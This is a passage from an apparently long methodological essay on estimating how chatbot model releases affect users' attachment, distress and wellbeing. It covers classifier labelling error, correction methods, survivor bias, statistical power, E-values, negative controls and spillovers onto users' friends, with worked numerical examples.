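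OpenAI's attachment figure has the same weakness, and any later estimate will describe a different population of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports growth across age groups, in more countries and among people with typically feminine names. If the growing groups talk about their feelings more often, the 0.15 percent will rise even if nobody has become more attached. OpenAI also expects to keep revising its definitions and warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. It could correct for these revisions by applying each new definition to a stored sample of old conversations, where its privacy rules allow.

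Developers can separate some of these explanations with data they already have. To isolate the model's effect, they could have the old and new models answer the same user messages from late 2024, then label both sets of replies. Any difference would come from the models, because the users and their trust would be the same for both. To remove the effect of new arrivals, developers could follow only accounts that were active throughout. Neither method would show whether long-standing users had become more troubled or just more trusting. To find that out, a developer would have to ask the same people at intervals how they were and how freely they talked to the chatbot.

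## Can errors in the labels create or hide an effect?

Labelling errors can both create and hide an effect. Even if careful readers could agree on which users a label such as "emotionally attached" fits, a program would miss some of them and flag other people by mistake. If these mistakes are equally common in the two groups or periods being compared, the comparison usually understates the effect. It can also show an effect that doesn't exist if the mistakes are more common in one group or period than in the other, and a change of model is likely to cause such a difference.

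### Most flags for a rare problem are false

Three figures describe a classifier's errors:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that it flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of other people that it correctly leaves alone. The rest are false positives.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who are true cases.

Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. Take a million users, of whom 0.15 percent are attached to the chatbot, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent:

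- attached users flagged: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- other users flagged: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- precision: 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) = 12 percent

The flagged rate is 1.13 percent, more than seven times the true rate. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.85 percent of users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false positives matter most for rare content. In this example, raising the sensitivity to 95 percent would add 75 flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove nearly 5,000.

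OpenAI compares its classifiers to tests for rare diseases and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show heightened attachment. If that estimate were a simple count of flagged users, a fall in specificity of 0.05 percentage points would raise it by a third.

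### Equal errors shrink an effect

The flagged rate combines the true cases that the classifier catches with the other people it flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

difference in flagged rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

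Here the multiplier is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89. Suppose a new model raises the true rate of attachment from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. The flagged rate rises from 1.89 to 2.34 percent, an increase of 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.5. Labeling errors distort the percentage change much more, because false positives inflate the starting rate. The flagged rate rises by only 24 percent when attachment has risen by 50 percent.

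Drug trials that sort patients into responders and non-responders can underestimate benefits for the same reason, according to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* cautions that such errors don't always shrink an effect, particularly if researchers also mismeasured confounders.

### Unequal errors can invent one

Now suppose the new model doesn't change anyone's attachment, but its style is warmer and people reply more warmly. Someone who gets a good recipe types "love you, what would I do without you", and the classifier wrongly labels the message as a sign of attachment. The false-positive rate rises from 1.0 to 1.3 percent.

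| Per 100,000 users | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attached and flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Not attached but flagged | 990 | 1,287 |
| Flagged rate | 1.89% | 2.19% |

Attachment seems to have increased by 16 percent. This apparent increase comes from differential error, which is labelling error whose rate differs between the groups or periods being compared. Differential error can hide an effect just as easily. If the true rate had fallen by a third, to 0.67 percent, the new model's flagged rate would still have been 1.89 percent.

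A comparison between two groups can be wrong even when the average error in the labels is zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a model whose ratings are slightly too generous for one group and equally too harsh for the other. If the ratings for each group are off by half a point, the difference between the groups is off by a whole point.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far off an estimated effect will be. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study in which a program read patients' notes for side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the paper's scale. A program that was wrong at random 15 percent of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other programs were each right about 94 percent of the time. One mostly missed side effects among treated patients and gave 0.37, while the other mostly missed them among untreated patients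 and gave 1.43.

Random assignment doesn't stop label errors from distorting an effect, because it balances the people in the two groups but not the errors software makes when labelling them. Yang and Wang also reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. When human graders scored the children's essays, the estimated effect was 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores agreed best with the graders' didn't produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

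Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, found that labelling errors often change a study's conclusion. They had language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models they tried led to wrong conclusions about 31 percent of the time, more often because the errors hid a real difference than because they created a false one. Today's models are better, but that doesn't prevent researchers from choosing the labels that suit them. By choosing among models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could get a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect. A developer should therefore settle on the classifier and the wording of its prompt before looking at the results.

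The same caution applies if a developer asks a language model how conversations changed after a release and then turns its answer into a label. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) recommends finding such differences in one part of the data and having people check them in another.

### Why a model change brings its own errors

A natural experiment needs an event that changes what users are exposed to without changing how researchers measure the outcome. A new model can easily change both. If it asks more questions about people's lives, users may mention worries they had all along, and the classifier will detect more worries.

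The usual safeguards don't help much. Users in a comparison group still have the old model, so the rate of labelling errors in their conversations stays the same, and subtracting their change leaves the false effect in place. The trend before the release will look normal, because the new errors begin on the release date. Even an effect that disappears when the company restores the old model could be a labelling error, since the old style comes back too.

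How much users' language follows a chatbot's style is uncertain. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a friendly or a blunt chatbot that helped them find an embassy on a map. Only a few features of people's language changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but people had little reason to be affectionate during a short navigation task, and the example above needs only three extra mistakes per thousand users. Labelling only the user's messages would stop the classifier from reacting to the chatbot's words, but not to the user's warmer replies.

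Replacing the classifier partway through a series causes a similar error. If a better one raises specificity from 99.0 to 99.3 percent, the flagged rate falls from 1.89 to 1.59 percent, and attachment seems to have dropped by 16 percent though it hasn't changed. A developer may not know about the replacement if the classifier runs on another company's model.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled and regularly running the current classifier on them. Because the examples stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the classifier. When Li switched the classifier from one version of Google's Gemini to another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. But the examples all predate any new chatbot, so they can't show whether an unchanged classifier makes more mistakes on the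 new chatbot's conversations. To find that out, people have to check fresh conversations from each version of the chatbot.

Readers would have to check about 20,000 unattached users of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. They could instead check only flagged users. Precision falls from 48 to 41 percent in the example, and checking about 900 flagged users of each model would be enough to detect that.

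However, a developer who checks only flagged users can't find the cases the classifier missed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn adverts and then estimated how much more they paid. The model rarely flagged an office job, so its precision was high. But it missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and these paid more than the ones it found, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40 percent too small. Labelling more adverts wouldn't have helped, because the model would have kept making the same errors. Farahat used the labels to sort jobs into groups, but missed cases can also distort a measured outcome. If a new chatbot makes attached users less open about their attachment, the classifier may flag fewer users while its precision barely changes.

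### Correcting the flagged rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from a paper on medical tests, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It rearranges the formula for the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the warmer model, this gives

(0.0219 + 0.987 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.987 − 1) = 1.0 percent

which is correct. But if the developer measured specificity once, under the old model, and still uses 99 percent, the answer is

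(0.0219 + 0.990 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.990 − 1) = 1.3 percent

The correction has raised the false increase from 16 percent to about a third. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues therefore advise correcting each group separately, with its own sensitivity and specificity, unless there is good reason to think these are the same across groups.

A labeler's error rates can differ a great deal between the models it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model mark two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that false gap to 33 points. Even for a single chatbot, old error rates may stop applying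 as its users change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that sets of prompts differed more the further apart in time they were.

The correction is also imprecise when the classifier's accuracy was measured on few people. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a study in which 5.3 percent of pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4 percent, but its standard error was 3.7 points, largely because the data on the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. Corrected rates can come out below zero, which means that the assumed error rates can't be right. If a classifier flags nobody, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a flagged rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate when sensitivity is low.

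### Using a small sample to correct a large one

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine predictions for everyone with true values for a random few:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (true value − prediction) in the sample

The true value can be a human reader's label, but the user's own answer to a questionnaire is better for this purpose. Suppose a program predicts WHO-5 scores from chat logs, and the developer surveys a random sample of users before and after a release.

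| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction, all users | 57 | 58 |
| Average survey score minus prediction, sample | −1 | −3 |
| Corrected estimate | 56 | 55 |

Wellbeing rose by a point according to the predictions, but the corrected figures show that it fell by a point. The developer needs a new sample in each period because the program's errors may change when the model changes.

The corrected estimate is valid even if the predictions are bad, but bad predictions don't make it more precise than the survey alone and can make it less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving less weight to less informative predictions. With the best weight and a very large number of logs, the variance is 1 − r² times that of the survey alone, where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. Baseline adjustment in a trial has the same multiplier. If r is 0.2, 2,000 survey answers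 plus all the logs give about as precise an estimate as 2,083 answers without them. Sehgal and colleagues could predict depression only weakly from years of ChatGPT history, so the logs may well add little precision.

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each conversation or user, so that researchers can use the corrected values in a regression such as an interrupted time series. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, keep the prediction for anyone whom nobody has checked. For everyone else, they use

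corrected value = prediction + (true label − prediction) / probability of being checked

If readers check one in ten flagged users and one in a thousand of the rest, a flagged user who turns out not to be attached gets a value of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. An unflagged user who turns out to be attached gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.001 = 1,000. These values make no sense for an individual, but they average out correctly because each checked person stands in for many similar people whom nobody checked. The researcher must know everyone's chance of being checked, and that chance can't be zero for anyone.

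The method of analysis matters even when the classifier is good. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90 percent accurate, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. The classifiers in Do and colleagues' study of disrupted companions on Reddit were also about 90 percent accurate.

Large weights make the results noisy, though. Among a million users with a true rate of 1 percent, this classifier misses 1,000 attached people, and readers who check one in a thousand unflagged users will find about one of them. If they find two, the estimated rate will be 0.2 percentage points higher than if they find none. Readers can reduce the noise by checking a larger share of the unflagged users who are more likely to be attached, such as those who talk to the chatbot late at night. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (Nwankwo, 2025)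 develops a method for allocating a limited number of checks in this way, and applies it to social workers' notes on homeless people.

Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind reduced false positives to the expected level but missed many more real effects. In their tests, 100 human labels gave fewer false positives than 100,000 model labels, so a study with a small budget may do better to rely on human labels alone.

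All these methods rely on the human labels being correct. If the new model's warmth also leads readers to see attachment where there is none, the correction will preserve their mistake. Hiding the model's identity from readers helps. Farahat found signs that a reader who could see a job's salary judged whether the job was remote differently from one who couldn't. But readers may still recognise a warmer model from its replies.

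### Surveying users on both sides of the change

If the logs add so little, a developer may prefer to skip the classifier and send the WHO-5 to a random sample of users before a release and again some weeks later. No program has to interpret those answers, so a warmer chatbot can't cause one to misread them. With 5,000 answers each time and a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical sampling error of the change is 0.4 points.

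The survey has to be running before the release, so it can't be used to study a change that has already happened. It also can't separate the effect of the new model from that of a holiday or a news story, so the developer still needs a comparison group. And even if users are invited at random, those who answer may not be a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance of answering depends on what the survey measures, every method it tests is biased, including simply averaging the answers. For example, if unhappy users ignore the survey more often after the release than before it, wellbeing will seem to improve.

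### When distressed users leave the logs

A perfect classifier would still mislead a developer who applied it only to the people who remained. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are distressed when the company releases a new model. The model makes another 200 people distressed, and 500 of the 1,200 then stop using the chatbot. The rate in the logs is now

700 / 99,500 = 0.7 percent

down from 1 percent. Distress has risen by 20 percent, but it looks as if it has fallen by 30 percent.

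This form of survivor bias is called selection after exposure, because the new model itself affected who stayed.

The remedy is to set the list of users before the change can affect it, as in an A/B test, where the analyst counts everyone assigned to a version. For a general release, the list could include everyone who used the chatbot in the month before. Following only accounts that were active both before and after the release would drop everyone who left, although it would keep new arrivals out of the figures.

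A complete list doesn't show how the 500 users who left are doing. If none of them is still distressed, the rate of distress among the original 100,000 users is 0.7 percent, and if all of them are, it is 1.2 percent. The developer can't tell from the logs whether distress rose or fell after the release.

The developer could use inverse-probability weighting, as Zhao and colleagues did for dropout, to give more weight to users who stayed but whose earlier conversations resembled those of users who left. But this assumes that two people with similar histories are doing equally well now, even though one of them has just stopped using the product.

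It is better to contact the leavers. If the developer emails a random sample of them and 80 percent of those who reply are still distressed, the estimate becomes

(700 + 0.80 × 500) / 100,000 = 1.1 percent

which is above the original 1 percent. The most distressed leavers may not reply, so the true figure could be higher still. A developer can reduce this risk by phoning some of the people who don't answer the email.

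## How small or rare an effect can be detected, and how much can hidden bias matter?

Even a carefully run study can be wrong by chance, or because it relies on a false assumption that nobody can check. Recruiting more people reduces only the error from chance, so a developer with millions of users can get a very precise answer that is wrong.

### How many people does a study need?

The power of a study is its probability of producing a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power and treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. *Statistical primer*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, gives a formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups. If d is the effect in standard deviations, each group needs

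n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires about 6,300 people per group, and detecting half that effect would require four times as many. Zhao and colleagues planned their two-week break to detect 0.30 SD, which requires about 175 per group. Adjusting for a study baseline that correlates 0.7 with the final score would reduce the number needed for 0.05 SD from about 6,300 to about 3,200 per group.

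Rare outcomes need far larger studies. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people affected in the two groups, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of some severe outcome from 1.0 to 1.2 in 10,000. Detecting this takes about 4.3 million people per group, because even in a group that large, the chatbot would add only about 86 cases to the 430 expected without it. If researchers use a classifier that also wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000 people, they need about 44 million per group.

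The published trials are much too small to detect rare harms. According to Platformer, OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week, so it could easily miss a chatbot that doubled the risk.

Researchers can study rare harms with fewer people by starting with those who have already had the bad outcome. They might compare the past chatbot use of 500 people admitted to hospital with a first episode of mania with that of 500 similar people who weren't. This brings back the problem of reverse causation, though, since someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night.

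### Why small trials overstate effects

Suppose a new chatbot style raises loneliness by 0.05 SD, and many teams test it in trials of the same size.

| People per group | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant estimate | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12% | 0.12 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 2,000 | 35% | 0.06 SD | 0.08 SD |
| 6,300 | 80% | 0.03 SD | 0.06 SD |

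With 500 people per group, a trial reaches statistical significance only if it overestimates the effect by chance. If journals and newspapers report mainly those trials, readers will think the effect is three times as large as it is.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows that this exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50 percent. Below 10 percent, significant results are also fairly likely to point in the wrong direction. One example is a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Other research suggests that any real difference is well under one point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result from a study of that size would overstate it by a factor of about 25 on average and have a 40 percent chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

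This calculation requires a guess at the true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be inflated. For a chatbot trial, a researcher might start from the 0.06 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for giving up Facebook, but a different guess would give a different answer. Gelman's paper recommends the method so firmly that Lakens (2025) was surprised to find Gelman saying he wouldn't use it in practice. Publishing every trial, significant or not, and averaging the results would avoid much of the inflation without any guess.

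### When the average hides people who were harmed

If 98 percent of users gain 0.02 SD and the other 2 percent lose 0.98 SD, the average effect is exactly zero. A chatbot with these effects would look harmless in any trial that reported only averages. Comparing how many people in each group have severe symptoms would reveal more, although the trial would still have to be large.

Researchers can't count the people a chatbot harmed, because they can't observe how the same person would have done both with and without it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) explains that they can still calculate limits on the share harmed. If 70 percent of people in a randomised trial do well with the chatbot and 70 percent do well without it, the chatbot may have changed nothing, or it may have harmed 30 percent of people and helped a different 30 percent. The share harmed could therefore be anything from zero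 to 30 percent.

In general, the lower limit is the share doing well without the chatbot minus the share doing well with it, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is either the share doing well without it or the share doing badly with it, whichever is smaller. Researchers can often narrow the range by calculating the limits separately for people who differed at the start:

| At the start | Doing well without the chatbot | Doing well with it | Share harmed |
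|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely (half of participants) | 50% | 45% | 5% to 50% |
| Not lonely (the other half) | 90% | 95% | 0% to 5% |
| Everyone | 70% | 70% | 2.5% to 27.5% |

The average effect is still zero, but now the developer knows that the chatbot harmed at least 2.5 percent of people. This is another reason to measure loneliness at the start of a trial. The researchers should choose the subgroups in advance, because if they test 20 separate subgroups and the chatbot affects nobody, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant effect.

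### What size of effect matters?

If the standard deviation of the WHO-5 is 20 points, an effect of 0.05 SD is one point. Changing one answer by one step moves the score by four points, so hardly anyone would notice a one-point effect in themselves.

Even a small effect can change the outcome for many people when a chatbot has 800 million weekly users. Suppose that depression scores follow a bell curve and 10 percent of users are above a clinical cut-off. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 standard deviations, the share above the cut-off becomes 10.9 percent, which is about 7 million more people. If the rate of a severe outcome rises from 1.0 to 1.2 in 10,000, 16,000 more people would have that outcome.

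Multiplying by 800 million also multiplies any error. If hidden bias produced the 0.05 SD, the 7 million extra cases don't exist.

The number of troubled users doesn't measure how many people a chatbot has harmed. Platformer calculated from OpenAI's percentages that each week 560,000 ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million express suicidal intent. Many of these people would have been in trouble without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. The figures are still a strong reason to make ChatGPT respond well to such people.

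Whether a small effect justifies action depends on the action's downsides. A developer choosing between two equally useful conversational styles might as well pick the one that is better by 0.02 SD. A government considering a ban should want evidence of a larger harm, because a ban also removes benefits that wellbeing questionnaires don't measure.

### Assuming the worst about missing answers

Suppose 60 percent of users answer a follow-up survey and half of those, or 30 percent of all users, are doing well. If nobody in the missing 40 percent is doing well, the true share is 30 percent, and if all of them are, it is 70 percent. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about the people who didn't answer. Inviting ten times as many users wouldn't narrow the bounds unless a larger share replied.

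The same reasoning applies to missing counterfactuals. Imagine that half of a population uses chatbots, and that 60 percent of users and 70 percent of non-users are doing well. Nobody knows how the non-users would fare with a chatbot or the users without one, so the calculation allows anything from 0 to 100 percent for each:

- if everyone used chatbots: 30 to 80 percent doing well
- if nobody did: 35 to 85 percent doing well
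- effect: from 30 − 85 = −55 to 80 − 35 = +45 percentage points

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) shows that such bounds are half as wide as the range that was possible before anyone collected data. They also always include zero, so we can never tell from them whether chatbots help or harm people on average.

Bounds this wide rarely help anyone make a decision, and they include absurd possibilities along with likely ones. Researchers can narrow them by adding one assumption at a time. For example, assuming that people who ignored the follow-up survey are doing no better on average than those who answered shrinks the range from 30–70 percent to 30–50 percent. Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

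### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. The odds of at least moderate depression were 29 percent higher among daily AI users than among other respondents (95 percent interval 15 to 46 percent). The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, income and education, but couldn't rule out the influence of earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

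An E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain such a result completely. The formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio, or the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. More than a quarter of the participants had at least moderate symptoms, and when an outcome is this common, an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. The square root of 1.29 is 1.14, which gives an E-value of 1.53. For the lower end of the interval, the E-value is 1.35.

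A confounder could therefore explain the whole result if it were 1.53 times as common among daily users and made depression 1.53 times as likely. If one of these links is weaker, the other has to be stronger. Suppose that 27 percent of daily users and 20 percent of other people have been depressed before, and that this quadruples their risk of being depressed now. Even if AI has no effect, the risk ratio will be

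(1 + 3 × 0.27) / (1 + 3 × 0.20) = 1.13

which is almost the entire association. A difference of this size is plausible. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another American survey, found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. The invented difference between 27 and 20 percent corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 1.5, though the link with daily use for any purpose may be weaker than the link with seeking support. Perlis and colleagues' result is thus poor evidence that AI causes depression, even before considering that depressed people may turn to AI more.

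Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, object that an E-value is only a rearranged risk ratio and contains no information about the confounders. They used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study painkillers and psychiatric diagnoses, and treated the result adjusted for all 14 recorded confounders as the truth. Without adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24 instead of 1.15, and its E-value was 1.79. Taken together, the 14 confounders had maximum risk ratios of about 10 with painkiller use and 261 with psychiatric diagnoses, both far above 1.79, yet the bias was small. An E-value can therefore make a sound result look fragile. It can also make a weak result look safe, because many modest confounders may add up to a strong one.

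In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) defend the E-value but agree that its meaning depends on what is being studied. An E-value of 2 is less reassuring for suicide than for deaths from all causes, because some known risk factors raise the risk of suicide fivefold or tenfold. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) suspect that researchers tend to report E-values when they are large and leave them out otherwise.

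### Looking for effects that can't exist

Researchers can also search for hidden bias by repeating the analysis where the true effect must be zero. If an effect still appears, something other than the chatbot produced it.

A **negative-control outcome** is something the chatbot can't have changed. Suppose researchers find that new users of a companion app are lonelier than other people, but worry that break-ups explain the difference. They could check whether the users were also more likely to have moved house in the month before signing up. Break-ups often lead people to move, but the app can't have caused a move that happened before they joined.

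A **negative-control exposure** is something that can't plausibly affect the outcome, such as checking a weather app when the outcome is loneliness. People who talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m. may be lonely because of the chatbot, or because whatever keeps them awake also makes them lonely. If people who check a weather app at 3 a.m. are just as lonely, the chatbot is probably not the cause.

Both checks work only if the control shares the bias that worries the researchers. Whether someone's parents divorced twenty years ago, for instance, would be a poor control for a recent break-up. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, stress that nobody can verify this assumption, and cite a review of 184 papers, only 4.3 percent of which explained why it should hold. Two opposite biases can also cancel out, leaving no effect on the control. *Negative controls*,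 an article on the method's pitfalls, points out that an effect on the control may come from measurement error rather than confounding.

With a **placebo date**, researchers pretend that an event happened earlier than it did. If a company released a model on 1 June, researchers could hide the data from the last two weeks of May, predict it from the preceding months, and compare the prediction with the actual data. A large gap would mean the method finds effects where there are none. Placebo tests across regions in synthetic control studies use the same logic.

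Gelman (2018) warns against treating a non-significant placebo result as a pass, as researchers often do. Suppose a model release appears to raise loneliness by 0.10 SD, with a standard error of 0.04, while the placebo date gives 0.06 SD with the same standard error. Only the estimate for the real date is significant. But the two estimates differ by 0.04 SD, with a standard error of nearly 0.06 if they are independent, so bias could account for the whole result. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals. In these simulations, trend differences that the usual tests would catch only half the time often produced a bias at least as large as the estimated effect.

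*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) sets out a stricter version of the test, which requires evidence that any placebo effect is small. The researchers decide in advance how large a placebo effect they could tolerate, perhaps 0.02 SD, and the design passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A small, noisy study will then fail because its interval is too wide, instead of passing because it found no significant placebo effect.

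Placebo tests are especially useful when users choose when to use a chatbot. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) examined whether people search the web more after getting an answer from an AI. Searches did increase, but they rose about 75 percent as much after placebo timestamps, which the researchers inserted at moments when nothing had happened. People tend to be active online in bursts, so one activity often follows another without causing it. Comparing the AI answers with moments of similar recent activity removed most of the increase. A study of mood after chatbot conversations would need the same check, because people may open a chatbot when they are already upset. But a realistic placebo test can miss the problem, as it did in simulations where the AI had no effect but the timing of its use depended on recent history that the matching ignored.

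Some robustness checks can't detect hidden bias. In their Character.AI follow-up, Zhang and colleagues also simulated each person's use at a date between the two surveys by blending the person's answers from both, and the link with lower wellbeing remained. But blending wouldn't remove the influence of an event between the surveys, such as a bereavement.

### When a user's friends are affected too

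Comparisons between individuals can also mislead when the no-interference assumption fails, for example because someone's evening with a companion app leaves a friend alone. Suppose researchers give the app to a random half of the pupils in some schools and to nobody in others, with these average WHO-5 scores:

| | Pupils with the app | Pupils without it | School average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools where nobody gets it | none | 60 | 60 |
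| Schools where half get it | 60 | 58 | 59 |

In the schools that have it, the app did not change its users' scores but lowered their classmates' scores by two points. Users therefore scored two points higher than their classmates, and an ordinary randomised trial inside one school would show a benefit, although the average pupil was worse off.

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as schools, families or towns, instead of individuals. Researchers then compare schools where everyone is offered the app with schools where nobody is. This comparison includes effects on classmates but misses effects on friends elsewhere.

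It also requires many more people, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. The number needed in an ordinary trial must be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pupils surveyed at each school and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 5. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD then takes about 31,000 pupils per group, from 157 schools. Surveying only 50 pupils at each school reduces the total to about 12,500, but they must come from 250 schools.

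Researchers can learn more by randomising in two stages. They first randomly assign each school to give the app to no pupils, half of them or all of them. In the schools assigned to give it to half, they then choose those pupils at random. They can estimate the effect on bystanders by comparing pupils without the app in these schools with pupils in schools where nobody has it. They can estimate the effect on the whole community by comparing schools where everyone has the app with schools where nobody does.

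A chatbot company usually doesn't know who its users' friends are, but it knows which accounts share a family plan, employer or university, and it could randomise new features by group. There are many families, but randomising by family will miss effects on friends and colleagues. Randomising by town would capture more of people's social lives, but there are fewer towns, and people move between them.

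Where randomisation is impossible, researchers can compare universities that gave all their students a chatbot this year with similar ones that will do so next year. They need wellbeing surveys from several earlier years to check whether the two groups were following parallel trends. They also need many universities, because with one early adopter and one late one, even 40,000 completed questionnaires provide only a single comparison.
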